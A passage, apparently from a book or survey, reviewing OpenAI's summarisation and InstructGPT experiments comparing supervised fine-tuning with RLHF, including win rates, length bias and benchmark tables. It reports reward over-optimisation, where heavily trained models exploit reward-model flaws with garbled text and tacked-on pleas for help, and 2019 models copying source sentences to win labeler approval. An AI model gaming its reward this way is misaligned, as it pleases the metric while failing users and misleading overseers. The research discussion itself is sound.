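Their other test kept the summaries at normal length but replaced the preference judgments with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words appear in the same order in a human-written reference. Scoring a summary by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Fresh samples didn't improve the score, which went from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass over the stored comparisons raised it to 0.358. This result doesn't follow from the mistakes argument. A more mundane explanation may be that the reward model, which never saw the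 references, predicted ROUGE-L too poorly to be useful for training.

The researchers claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others, and they tested it on one kind of task with small models.

If they are right, reinforcement learning has an advantage only because data is limited. With unlimited comparisons, DPO would train the writing model just as well. They saw no sign of the gap closing as they varied the amount of data up to the full summarisation set, which suggests that closing it would take much more data, even for a fairly simple task. They expect a larger gap in long conversations and agent work, where checking a result may be far easier than planning the steps that lead to it.

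## OpenAI's 2020 summarisation experiment

Two years before InstructGPT, OpenAI used much the same procedure on a single task, summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported that a model trained with RLHF wrote better summaries than an SFT model ten times its size. But the SFT models had learned from summaries of mixed quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether SFT on better summaries would have worked as well.

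### The 2019 models that learned to copy

The 2020 experiment was partly a response to an earlier OpenAI experiment. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers chose the best of four summaries, up to 60,000 times per task, and the researchers ran reinforcement learning on the pretrained model without SFT first.

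Labelers preferred the resulting Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labelers slightly preferred the even cruder method of taking the first three sentences of the text, which beat the model in 55% of Reddit comparisons and 60% of news comparisons.

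The researchers instructed labelers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries themselves, they found 26 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from an SFT model. They also suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences to work faster. Labelers picked the same Reddit summary as the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and about 60% for agreement between researchers.

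In one variant, reinforcement learning started from an SFT model, and whole-sentence copying fell to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. So the SFT stage still strongly influenced how the model wrote after reinforcement learning, even though labelers preferred the copying model to this one in 80% of Reddit comparisons.

### How the 2020 experiment worked

To get good human judgments, Stiennon and colleagues trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On a subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

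The demonstrations came from Reddit users, who often end a long post with their own summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). From about 3 million posts, the researchers kept 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Roughly two thirds of these were about relationships. The researchers held out about 5% of the posts and used the rest for SFT, training GPT-3-style models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters for one pass through the data.

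For RLHF, the team collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, which came from Reddit users, SFT models and models trained on earlier feedback. The team then fitted reward models with the pairwise loss described earlier and trained the 1.3B and 6.7B SFT models using PPO with a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7B model alone.

Labelers compared each model's summaries with those written by the Reddit users. They preferred the 13B SFT model's summaries 43% of the time, the 1.3B RLHF model's 61% of the time, and the 6.7B RLHF model's roughly 70% of the time. On this task, adding RLHF improved the summaries more than making the SFT model ten times larger.

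Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave an overall 7 to 45% of the 6.7B RLHF model's summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the summaries Reddit users wrote. The RLHF models improved on accuracy, coherence and especially coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes.

In one post, a woman with two jobs had forgotten to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she had no shifts that week. The 6.7B SFT model wrote that she had been scheduled for the wrong week, and its summary got a 3. The RLHF model described the mistake correctly and got a 5. The woman's own summary, which got a 6, also mentioned that the boss was intimidating and that she wanted to apologise.

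*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a close reproduction of the experiment outside OpenAI, using openly released Pythia models of several sizes.

### Transfer to news articles

The researchers also tested the Reddit models, without further training, on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. None of the comparisons used to train the reward models involved news, so this test helps show whether RLHF had taught the models something general about summarising.

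| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B base model, shown example summaries | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B, RLHF on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B, SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The RLHF model scored close to a model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on news summaries, while the Reddit SFT model did slightly worse than a base model with examples in its prompt. Summary length explains part of the gap between the two Reddit models, but probably not most of it. The researchers estimated that another 100 characters would raise the SFT model's rating by 0.38 points and the RLHF model's by 0.87. At those rates, the 48-character difference between their summaries would account for about 0.2 to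 0.4 points of the 0.84-point gap.

Copying three sentences from the article easily beat the reference summaries, though, so nearly matching the references is a modest result. The references were highlights written for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers looked at 20 cases where labelers strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article.

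### How much of the gain was length

RLHF also taught the models to write longer summaries of Reddit posts. To estimate how much length affected labelers' choices, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the choices from which models had written the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths. They then used it to predict the choices for summaries of equal length. The 6.7B RLHF model's win rate against summaries written by Reddit users fell by about 5 points, to around 65%. Length differences explained about a third of its advantage over the SFT model of the same size.

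That third is probably the easiest part for SFT to match, because developers could select longer demonstrations. The preference for longer summaries is also partly justified, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, and coverage was where the RLHF models improved most.

The reward model was biased towards length, however. The researchers had some labelers improve summaries and others compare the edited versions with the originals. When the edit had made a summary longer, the 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time, about as often as people preferred it. When the edit had made a summary shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 66% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. (The paper's main text gives the reward model's figure as 62.6%.) So reinforcement learning was pushing the model towards longer summaries somewhat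 more than the labelers' preferences justified.

### The missing baseline

Most of the gap remains after adjusting for length, but this doesn't show that RLHF was necessary. SFT could only imitate summaries that Reddit users, without training or instructions from OpenAI, had written for their own posts. Labelers gave the top rating to fewer than a quarter of those summaries. The RLHF models also learned from about 65,000 judgments by people the researchers had trained to apply a particular standard, and labelers from the same project then judged the results.

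RLHF therefore differed from SFT both in its training procedure and in having much better information about what the judges wanted. Running SFT on summaries written by the same labelers would have separated these two effects. Reinforcement learning would have been unnecessary for this task if the resulting model had matched the RLHF model, but the case for RLHF would be much stronger if it had still fallen well short.

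Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this. They explain in their appendix on baselines that a fair comparison would have required spending a similar amount of labeler time on high-quality demonstrations, which they considered prohibitively expensive. This seems reasonable, given that collecting the preference comparisons had already taken thousands of hours.

Giving supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) equal labeler time is the right comparison for a developer deciding what to pay people to do, but it doesn't quite test whether RLHF is necessary. Writing a summary takes longer than comparing two, so the SFT model would get fewer examples. It could do worse with equal labeler time and still catch up if given more demonstrations.

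### Later tests with better demonstrations

OpenAI ran a version of the missing comparison the following year. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) called it a significant open question whether reinforcement learning on comparisons was better than SFT on the same number of good demonstrations. The researchers had the same trained labelers write demonstrations and compare summaries of book passages, then trained 6B models on different amounts of this data.

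A model trained with RLHF on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons performed about as well as an SFT model trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, the RLHF model was significantly better than an SFT model trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Extra demonstrations were helping less, and at that point comparisons became more useful to collect.

Labelers also made comparisons about three times as fast as demonstrations. If a comparison takes one unit of labeler time and a demonstration takes three, the smaller RLHF model needed 20,000 units and the equally good SFT model needed 30,000. The larger RLHF model needed 40,000 and beat an SFT model that needed 60,000.

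This is good evidence that RLHF was the more efficient choice once the model was already fairly competent. It is weaker evidence that SFT couldn't have reached the same quality, since the experiment stopped at 20,000 demonstrations and covered one task at one model size. The RLHF models also started from SFT models, so the result doesn't support dropping demonstrations altogether.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, reused the Reddit task and hired experienced annotators to write new summaries. Human evaluators preferred these to the Reddit users' own summaries 72% of the time, which confirms that the 2020 demonstrations left a lot of room for improvement. Collecting all the data, including other feedback and the final evaluations, cost $40,000.

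However, when the researchers used SFT to train the 175B version of GPT-3 on 5,000 of the new summaries, evaluators preferred its summaries to the human-written ones only 28.9% of the time. Sampling 64 summaries from OpenAI's FeedME model and using a reward model to pick the best worked better than any method that used fine-tuning alone.

The researchers then combined the approaches. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on summaries that a model had revised in response to written criticism. Fine-tuning alone gave a win rate of 31.3%, and adding best-of-64 sampling raised it to 50.8%, level with the human writers.

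So good demonstrations aren't always enough, at least in this quantity. But 5,000 demonstrations is a small number compared with the more than 100,000 that Stiennon and colleagues used, and the sampling method probably hurt SFT. Scheurer and colleagues sampled tokens with considerable randomness, whereas the 2020 team had found that always taking the most likely token gave better summaries. Best-of-64 is less affected by this because it can discard bad samples, so some of its advantage may come from fixing a problem that SFT could have avoided simply by always taking the most likely token.

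### Judgment without reinforcement learning

Scheurer and colleagues got their best result without any reinforcement learning, although they still needed human comparisons and a reward model.

Stiennon and colleagues report similar evidence in an appendix to the 2020 paper, where they compared PPO with best-of-n sampling from the SFT model. Labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be similar in quality when their average reward model scores were the same. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the reward model and not from anything special about reinforcement learning. It also suggests that the SFT model could already write many of the better summaries but rarely did so on the first attempt.

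Best-of-n sampling and PPO still lead to different behaviour. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the SFT model is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is only 5.2 for $n=512$. PPO moved the final 1.3B RLHF model much further, to a divergence of 18, but that model could produce a good summary in one attempt, which matters a lot to anyone running a product.

### Pushing too hard against the reward model

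Moving further from the SFT model is only useful while the reward model still accurately predicts which summaries people prefer. To find where it stops doing so, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties, and had labelers compare the models' summaries with the Reddit users' own.

Light training improved the summaries. With further training, the reward model predicted more improvement, but labelers' preference for the summaries fell. Eventually, the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less. This is known as over-optimisation.

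The most heavily trained model, at a KL divergence of about 250, wrote in a bizarre style. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended by asking for help. Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, debt and old scars had nearly the same wording. They still conveyed roughly what each post was about.

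The pleas for help may have come from the reward model. In another test, the researchers took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where users aren't looking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3B reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. Most of the posts used in training were about relationships, where such questions are common, so the model may have learned to score summaries higher for including them.

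Whatever the exact cause, no labeler wanted this style, and SFT on the Reddit summaries seems very unlikely to have produced it. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce behaviour that comes from the reward model's mistakes.

Human judgments are too expensive for measuring this effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, optimised against those, and checked the results with the gold model. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score $R$ closely followed these formulas:

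$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $\log d=a/b-1$, where it equals $b\,d$. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20. By a divergence of 148, it has fallen back to zero, its level before training. Reducing $b$ to 0.35 moves the peak to a divergence of 41 and raises it to 2.24.

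Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were barely better than chance. Making the assistant model larger hardly changed the divergence at which the score peaked.

More surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, so the numbers shouldn't be taken as safe limits for a real assistant. How far developers can optimise against a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons is still an open question, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses theoretically.

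The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO and related methods. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

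## OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiment

The summarisation experiments covered one task at a time. In the InstructGPT experiment, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same procedure to almost anything a customer might ask of GPT-3, from writing rap lyrics to classifying tweets. Labelers preferred the finished model to an SFT model of the same size in 73.4% of comparisons. But the SFT model had seen few prompts like the ones in the test, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to RLHF. The SFT model did better than the finished model on some traits, most notably in inventing facts less often.

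### How the experiment worked

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It screened candidates on how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best, and on how well they answered sensitive prompts. The contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the models' answers and judged the finished models. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

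Most of the prompts came from customers trying an earlier InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained by SFT alone and released in January 2021. Training that model required prompts that read like instructions, which customers rarely sent to GPT-3, so labelers wrote them. In the 2022 experiment, the labelers' prompts still made up most of the demonstration data, while customer prompts made up most of the other data.

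| Data | Prompts | Share from customers | Median prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for SFT | 12,725 | 11% | 283 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 33,207 | 80% | 64 |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 100% | 62 |
| Test set | 3,196 | 100% | 49 |

The researchers trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. All three sizes learned from the same 6B reward model, because a 175B reward model was less stable in training. There were also two versions of the reinforcement-learning step. Plain PPO maximised the RLHF objective $J(\theta)$ given earlier, with $\beta$ at 0.02. The other version, PPO-ptx, also rewarded the model for predicting text from GPT-3's pretraining data:

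$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\theta)=J(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a passage of pretraining text, and $\gamma$, set at 27.8, is the weight of the extra term. OpenAI added this term to stop the model from getting worse at tasks unrelated to customers' requests. In the paper, "InstructGPT" normally means the PPO-ptx model.

The KL penalty was light, but labelers gave poor ratings both to models trained without it and to models trained with one 100 times stronger.

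Training the 175B SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). The 175B PPO-ptx model took 60, and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. When it announced the models, OpenAI pointed out that its method used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and argued that the method therefore mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. This is plausible, but using little compute doesn't prove it. A well-chosen prompt also improved GPT-3's answers without any training, which is better evidence.

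### How much each step added

To give base GPT-3 a fair chance, two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a customer's request, and the team used the text that led to the highest reward-model score. Labelers preferred GPT-3's answers with this prompt to its answers without it. They liked the SFT model's answers more, and the PPO models' answers most.

The researchers also fine-tuned one copy of the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. The table gives the win rates that Ouyang and colleagues state as numbers, but not those they show only on graphs.

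| 175B model | InstructGPT's win rate against it | Its win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-3 | 85% | graph only |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% | 26.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 with the chosen prompt | 71% | graph only |
| SFT model | 73.4% | 50%, by definition |
| InstructGPT | 50%, by definition | 73.4% |

The experiment's most famous result is that labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to base GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. People sometimes take this to mean that a small RLHF model beat a huge SFT model, which the researchers didn't claim. The mistake is easy to make because a small RLHF model did beat an SFT model ten times its size in the 2020 experiment.

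The small InstructGPT model had also been through SFT, so its win over GPT-3 shows the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues obscure this when they conclude that "RLHF" made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did.

Comparing odds gives a rough estimate of whether the SFT step or the RLHF step was larger. InstructGPT beat base GPT-3 by about 5.7 to 1 and the SFT model by about 2.8 to 1. Dividing the first by the second suggests that the SFT model would beat base GPT-3 by about 2.1 to 1, or 67% of the time, which would make SFT the smaller step.

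However, the shortcut fails when checked against a real comparison. It predicts the SFT model would beat the FLAN model 56% of the time, but the true figure was 70%. It also puts the SFT model slightly behind GPT-3 with the chosen prompt, but labelers ranked it ahead. The shortcut seems to underrate SFT, so these win rates don't show which step was larger.

### How much the demonstrations mattered

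The FLAN and T0 comparisons are better evidence about SFT than about RLHF. Both models started from the same 175B GPT-3 as the SFT model and learned by imitation. Each trained on roughly a million examples, while the SFT model trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Labelers still preferred the SFT model to FLAN 70% of the time and to T0 73% of the time.

Replacing academic tasks with labelers' demonstrations made about as much difference as adding RLHF did afterwards. The effect of SFT therefore depends on the training data, so researchers can't measure it once and apply the result to every case.

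Ouyang and colleagues give two likely reasons. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The datasets also tend to lack the variety of real users' requests.

FLAN and T0 were weak baselines for demonstrations, though, because they weren't designed to produce a general assistant. A large gain over them doesn't show whether demonstrations better than the labelers' would have brought another gain of that size.

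### Following instructions

Labelers also checked answers for specific faults. OpenAI published averages across the three model sizes for four measures, two from these checks and two from public benchmarks.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Invented facts, when the answer should use only the given text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
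| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

SFT accounted for 6.9 of the 9.1 points of improvement in appropriateness, or about three quarters. This fits the view that SFT teaches a model the basic role of an assistant and RLHF refines it.

The paper's text says only that the PPO models were better than GPT-3 at following instructions and keeping to constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Both training stages included practice with constraints, which appeared in about a quarter of the prompts in both the demonstrations and the rankings. InstructGPT still had trouble with requests that combined several constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

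InstructGPT could also follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although at least 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and very little was code. This ability was somewhat inconsistent. When the researchers asked in Swedish for a story about a time-travelling frog, the model wrote one in English but kept calling the frog a "groda", the Swedish word. The paper compares these answers with GPT-3's but not with the SFT model's, so the ability may have come from either training stage.

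### Invented facts

On tasks such as summarising a text or answering questions about it, the SFT model invented facts in 7.8% of its answers and InstructGPT in 17.2% (the paper itself gives 21%). Both invented facts far less often than GPT-3, but RLHF seems to have reversed part of the improvement from SFT.

Length may explain some of this. Half of the demonstrations for labeler-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, and short answers leave little room for made-up details. In one example, the prompt contained a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list. The labeler's demonstration only named the ingredients. InstructGPT's list specified eight zucchini, a pound of beef and eight ounces of mushrooms, but those amounts weren't in the recipe. A shopper would probably find InstructGPT's list more useful if the amounts were right, and a labeler in a hurry might well rank it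 higher.

The labelers' instructions may also have contributed. OpenAI told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but reversed this order for the final evaluation. The reward model was therefore trained on the judgments of labelers who tolerated some invention if the answer was helpful. If that is the cause, reinforcement learning passed on a problem that was already in those judgments.

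Labelers still preferred InstructGPT overall, even though they were instructed to prioritize truthfulness when evaluating outputs for most tasks. Its other advantages must have outweighed the additional made-up information.

The low figure for SFT applies only to tasks where the facts are in the prompt. When a model has to answer from memory, SFT can make it invent more. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues describe new facts in the SFT data as a key cause, much as Schulman argued. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues found that the usual two-stage training often produced more false facts, and they traced the problem to both stages.

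### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA tests a model's own knowledge with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model can score well on truthfulness by giving noncommittal answers, so the test also counts answers that are both true and informative. In the automatically scored results below, from Ouyang and colleagues, each prompt included six example questions with answers before the test question.

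| Model | 1.3B: true / true and informative | 6B: true / true and informative | 175B: true / true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31.2% / 19.3% | 22.0% / 18.6% | 28.4% / 25.1% |
| SFT | 32.4% / 26.7% | 43.6% / 25.3% | 51.5% / 27.1% |
| PPO | 54.6% / 52.4% | 58.6% / 57.4% | 75.5% / 75.2% |
| PPO-ptx | 29.7% / 28.5% | 47.6% / 46.4% | 71.2% / 68.9% |

On this test, SFT made the 175B model more cautious. The share of true answers nearly doubled, but almost half of them were uninformative. RLHF made the model both more accurate and more useful, and nearly all of the PPO models' true answers were informative.

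The size of the gain is less certain. According to the paper's acknowledgements, two creators of TruthfulQA pointed out that the automatic scores overstated PPO's improvement. The researchers describe the improvement over GPT-3 in human ratings as small but significant, though the 1.3B PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3.

The ranking of the models also depended on the prompt. In another test, the researchers kept the six examples and told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The 175B SFT model then gave true answers 85.2% of the time, compared with 61.0% for the PPO-ptx model. The SFT model scored higher largely by avoiding the questions. Only 20.6% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 31.5% for PPO-ptx. The plain PPO model beat both on each measure, with 94.4% of its answers true and 58.8% both true and informative.

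### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave each model the beginnings of sentences, many of them rude or violent, and had an automatic system score the continuations. With an instruction to be respectful, the average score was 0.233 for the 175B GPT-3, 0.199 for SFT and 0.196 for PPO-ptx, so nearly all of the improvement came from the SFT stage. Without the instruction, SFT scored 0.211, and PPO-ptx, at 0.234, was no better than GPT-3.

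The models differed much more when told to be as biased and offensive as possible. The PPO-ptx model's score rose to 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3 and 0.256 for SFT, because InstructGPT was better at doing what the prompt asked. The researchers had prioritized helpfulness in training and left refusals for later work, which is also why InstructGPT gave practical tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store.

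People who rated the 175B models' continuations found the SFT model's the least toxic, but they also ranked them last and judged them the least natural. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model was producing very short or broken text. Short, bland answers are rarely toxic, so the SFT model's good score may reflect failure at the task as much as a tendency to avoid toxic language.

To measure bias, the researchers tested how evenly a model split its probability between two versions of a sentence, such as one where a mechanic is "he" and one where the mechanic is "she". They reported the entropy of the split in bits, with an even split scoring 1. The 175B GPT-3 scored 0.735, SFT 0.503, PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737. If each model split every pair in the same ratio, those scores would correspond to roughly 79/21, 89/11, 85/15 and 79/21.

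By this measure the SFT model was the most biased, although the researchers caution that the trained models may just be more certain of everything, stereotyped or not. The result is slightly surprising given the theoretical argument that imitation spreads probability while reward concentrates it. The SFT model's 16 passes through its demonstrations may explain it, since such repetition tends to make models overconfident.

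### Losses on other tasks

RLHF made the models worse at several standard language benchmarks, a decline the researchers call an "alignment tax". These are the 175B models' scores when the prompt included worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about numbers in a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
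| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

SFT lost a few points on three of the four tests, and plain PPO lost far more on the two reading tests and translation. Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss. A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well. With the 1.3B model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength failed to restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward.

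Labelers liked PPO and PPO-ptx about equally, so the pretraining text probably contributed little to InstructGPT's popularity. But it complicates comparisons of other traits, because PPO-ptx differs from the SFT model in both RLHF and the added pretraining text. For example, plain PPO's bias scores moved away from GPT-3's, while PPO-ptx's were almost the same as GPT-3's.

### Hedging

InstructGPT hedged needlessly in another of the paper's examples, as it had with the cannonball and the pumpkin. The prompt asked for a simple account of the "anxiety lump" people feel in the chest under stress. The labeler's demonstration directly described muscle tension and the vagus nerve. InstructGPT began by saying that a variety of factors might be involved, and never really explained the feeling. The model can't have copied its vagueness from that demonstration, and the example fits the researchers'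 suspicion that their instructions to labelers were partly to blame. But it is only one of five examples that the researchers picked from fifteen.

InstructGPT also hedged on some questions with false premises instead of rejecting the premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but many theories, and listed several. The researchers attribute the false-premise problem to a shortage of such prompts in training. They didn't test either explanation, and they don't report how often the SFT model hedged.

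### What the SFT baseline lacked

The two models behind the 73.4% win rate differed substantially in their training data as well as their training objective. The test prompts were short requests from customers. Only 1,430 of the SFT model's demonstrations answered customer prompts, while the reward model learned from rankings on more than 26,000 customer prompts and reinforcement learning used another 31,000. Labelers wrote the prompts for the other demonstrations, and many of these weren't independent, because OpenAI built several from one instruction by changing which examples it included.

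The RLHF model was therefore trained far more on the kind of request that labelers used to judge it. Its training also used much more human judgment. Ranking four to nine answers for each of 33,207 prompts gives about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairwise comparisons, before removing ties.

As in 2020, the experiment had no baseline in which labelers used their ranking time to write more demonstrations instead. OpenAI had already run this kind of comparison for book summaries, where RLHF did better once the model was fairly competent. RLHF may well have done better here too, but general requests are much more varied than book summaries, and a few thousand extra demonstrations on customer prompts could have been unusually useful to a model that had seen so few.

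The researchers could also have run SFT on more than 30,000 top-ranked answers, an even cheaper baseline because it needed no new labels. This would have given SFT much of the information about customers' prompts and labelers' preferences that reinforcement learning used, and made the experiment a fairer test of what reinforcement learning added. The researchers mention imitating a subset of the comparison data as an idea for future work, and OpenAI did use a related method for some of the models it later sold under similar names.

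The PPO models also started from separate SFT models rather than from the SFT baseline. Those starting models had made only two passes through the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. This is still a reasonable comparison of two finished products, but it doesn't measure a single model before and after reinforcement learning. The starting point probably matters little for the PPO models, since the researchers found PPO's results fairly insensitive to it.

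The researchers used the reward model to choose the final SFT model, the FLAN and T0 models, and GPT-3's prompt, so these baselines all benefited a little from the human rankings. They would probably have lost by more if they had been chosen without any preference data.

The effect of length is harder to judge because Ouyang and colleagues, unlike the 2020 team, don't estimate it. Their demonstrations were short, so the SFT model's responses were probably short too. If labelers disliked that brevity, longer demonstrations would have been an easy fix.

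The results don't seem to depend on the particular labelers who produced the training data. A separate group who produced none of it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reward models trained on data from four fifths of the labelers predicted the other fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for labelers whose data they had trained on. But both groups came from the same suppliers, so this is limited evidence about what the wider public would prefer.

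The customers were also a selected group. They had written their prompts for an instruction-following model, which put base GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

It is less clear whether the choice of prompts favoured SFT or RLHF. People who tried the supervised-only model may have stopped sending requests that it handled badly, which would hide some of the cases where RLHF could have helped most. But they kept using it and supplied most of the prompts for this experiment, so a model trained on demonstrations alone was already a usable assistant for those customers in 2021.

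## The GPT-3.5 models and the dispute over what made ChatGPT work

During 2022, OpenAI sold access to several fine-tuned language models through its API, the service that lets developers connect a model to their own software. OpenAI trained the best known of these, text-davinci-002, with FeedME, which uses only the SFT loss, though most outside researchers believed the model had gone through RLHF. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning, and ChatGPT came out a few days after it. People have since used these models to argue that RLHF makes assistants repetitive, and also that RLHF made ChatGPT a success, but the models are weaker evidence for either claim than they first appear.

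### How readers took text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it called RLHF its "core technique" for training the models and said they were now the default on its API. A footnote said that the deployed versions used a "slightly different" training method, which OpenAI promised to describe in a later publication. OpenAI didn't mention that this method left out reinforcement learning.

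Press coverage followed the main text. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) reported that OpenAI had used RLHF to fine-tune GPT-3, and Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) described people rating the model's answers. Both reported that InstructGPT was now the API's default. Ouyang and colleagues had used the name InstructGPT for the models trained with PPO, so a researcher who had read the paper and then used an "InstructGPT" model on the API would naturally assume it was the same kind of model.

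Late in 2022, OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers. According to the index, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were FeedME models, trained on human demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, while OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 using PPO with a reward model. The index also contained the first public mention of the name GPT-3.5. Until then, outsiders hadn't known that text-davinci-002 had a newer base model than text-davinci-001.

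| Model | Base model | Further training that OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | none |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | none |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | PPO with a reward model |
| ChatGPT, at launch | GPT-3.5 | RLHF, with added conversational data |

In early 2025, a user of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, called this a definitive case of OpenAI lying about its research. Another user replied that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper. This user thought the documentation was easy to misread, and that some OpenAI researchers had helped clear up the confusion but the organisation itself had done little. The first user then asked for one example of someone who had read the documentation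 correctly before the index appeared, and restated the charge, saying OpenAI had lied, or at least been extremely misleading, for ten months.

The reply seems right on the narrow point, because OpenAI did disclose that the deployed models used a different method, and neither side produced evidence that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. But "misleading" is still fair, because "slightly different" understates the change. The method drops reinforcement learning, which the main text of the same announcement presents as the core of the approach.

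### The post that blamed RLHF for repetitive output

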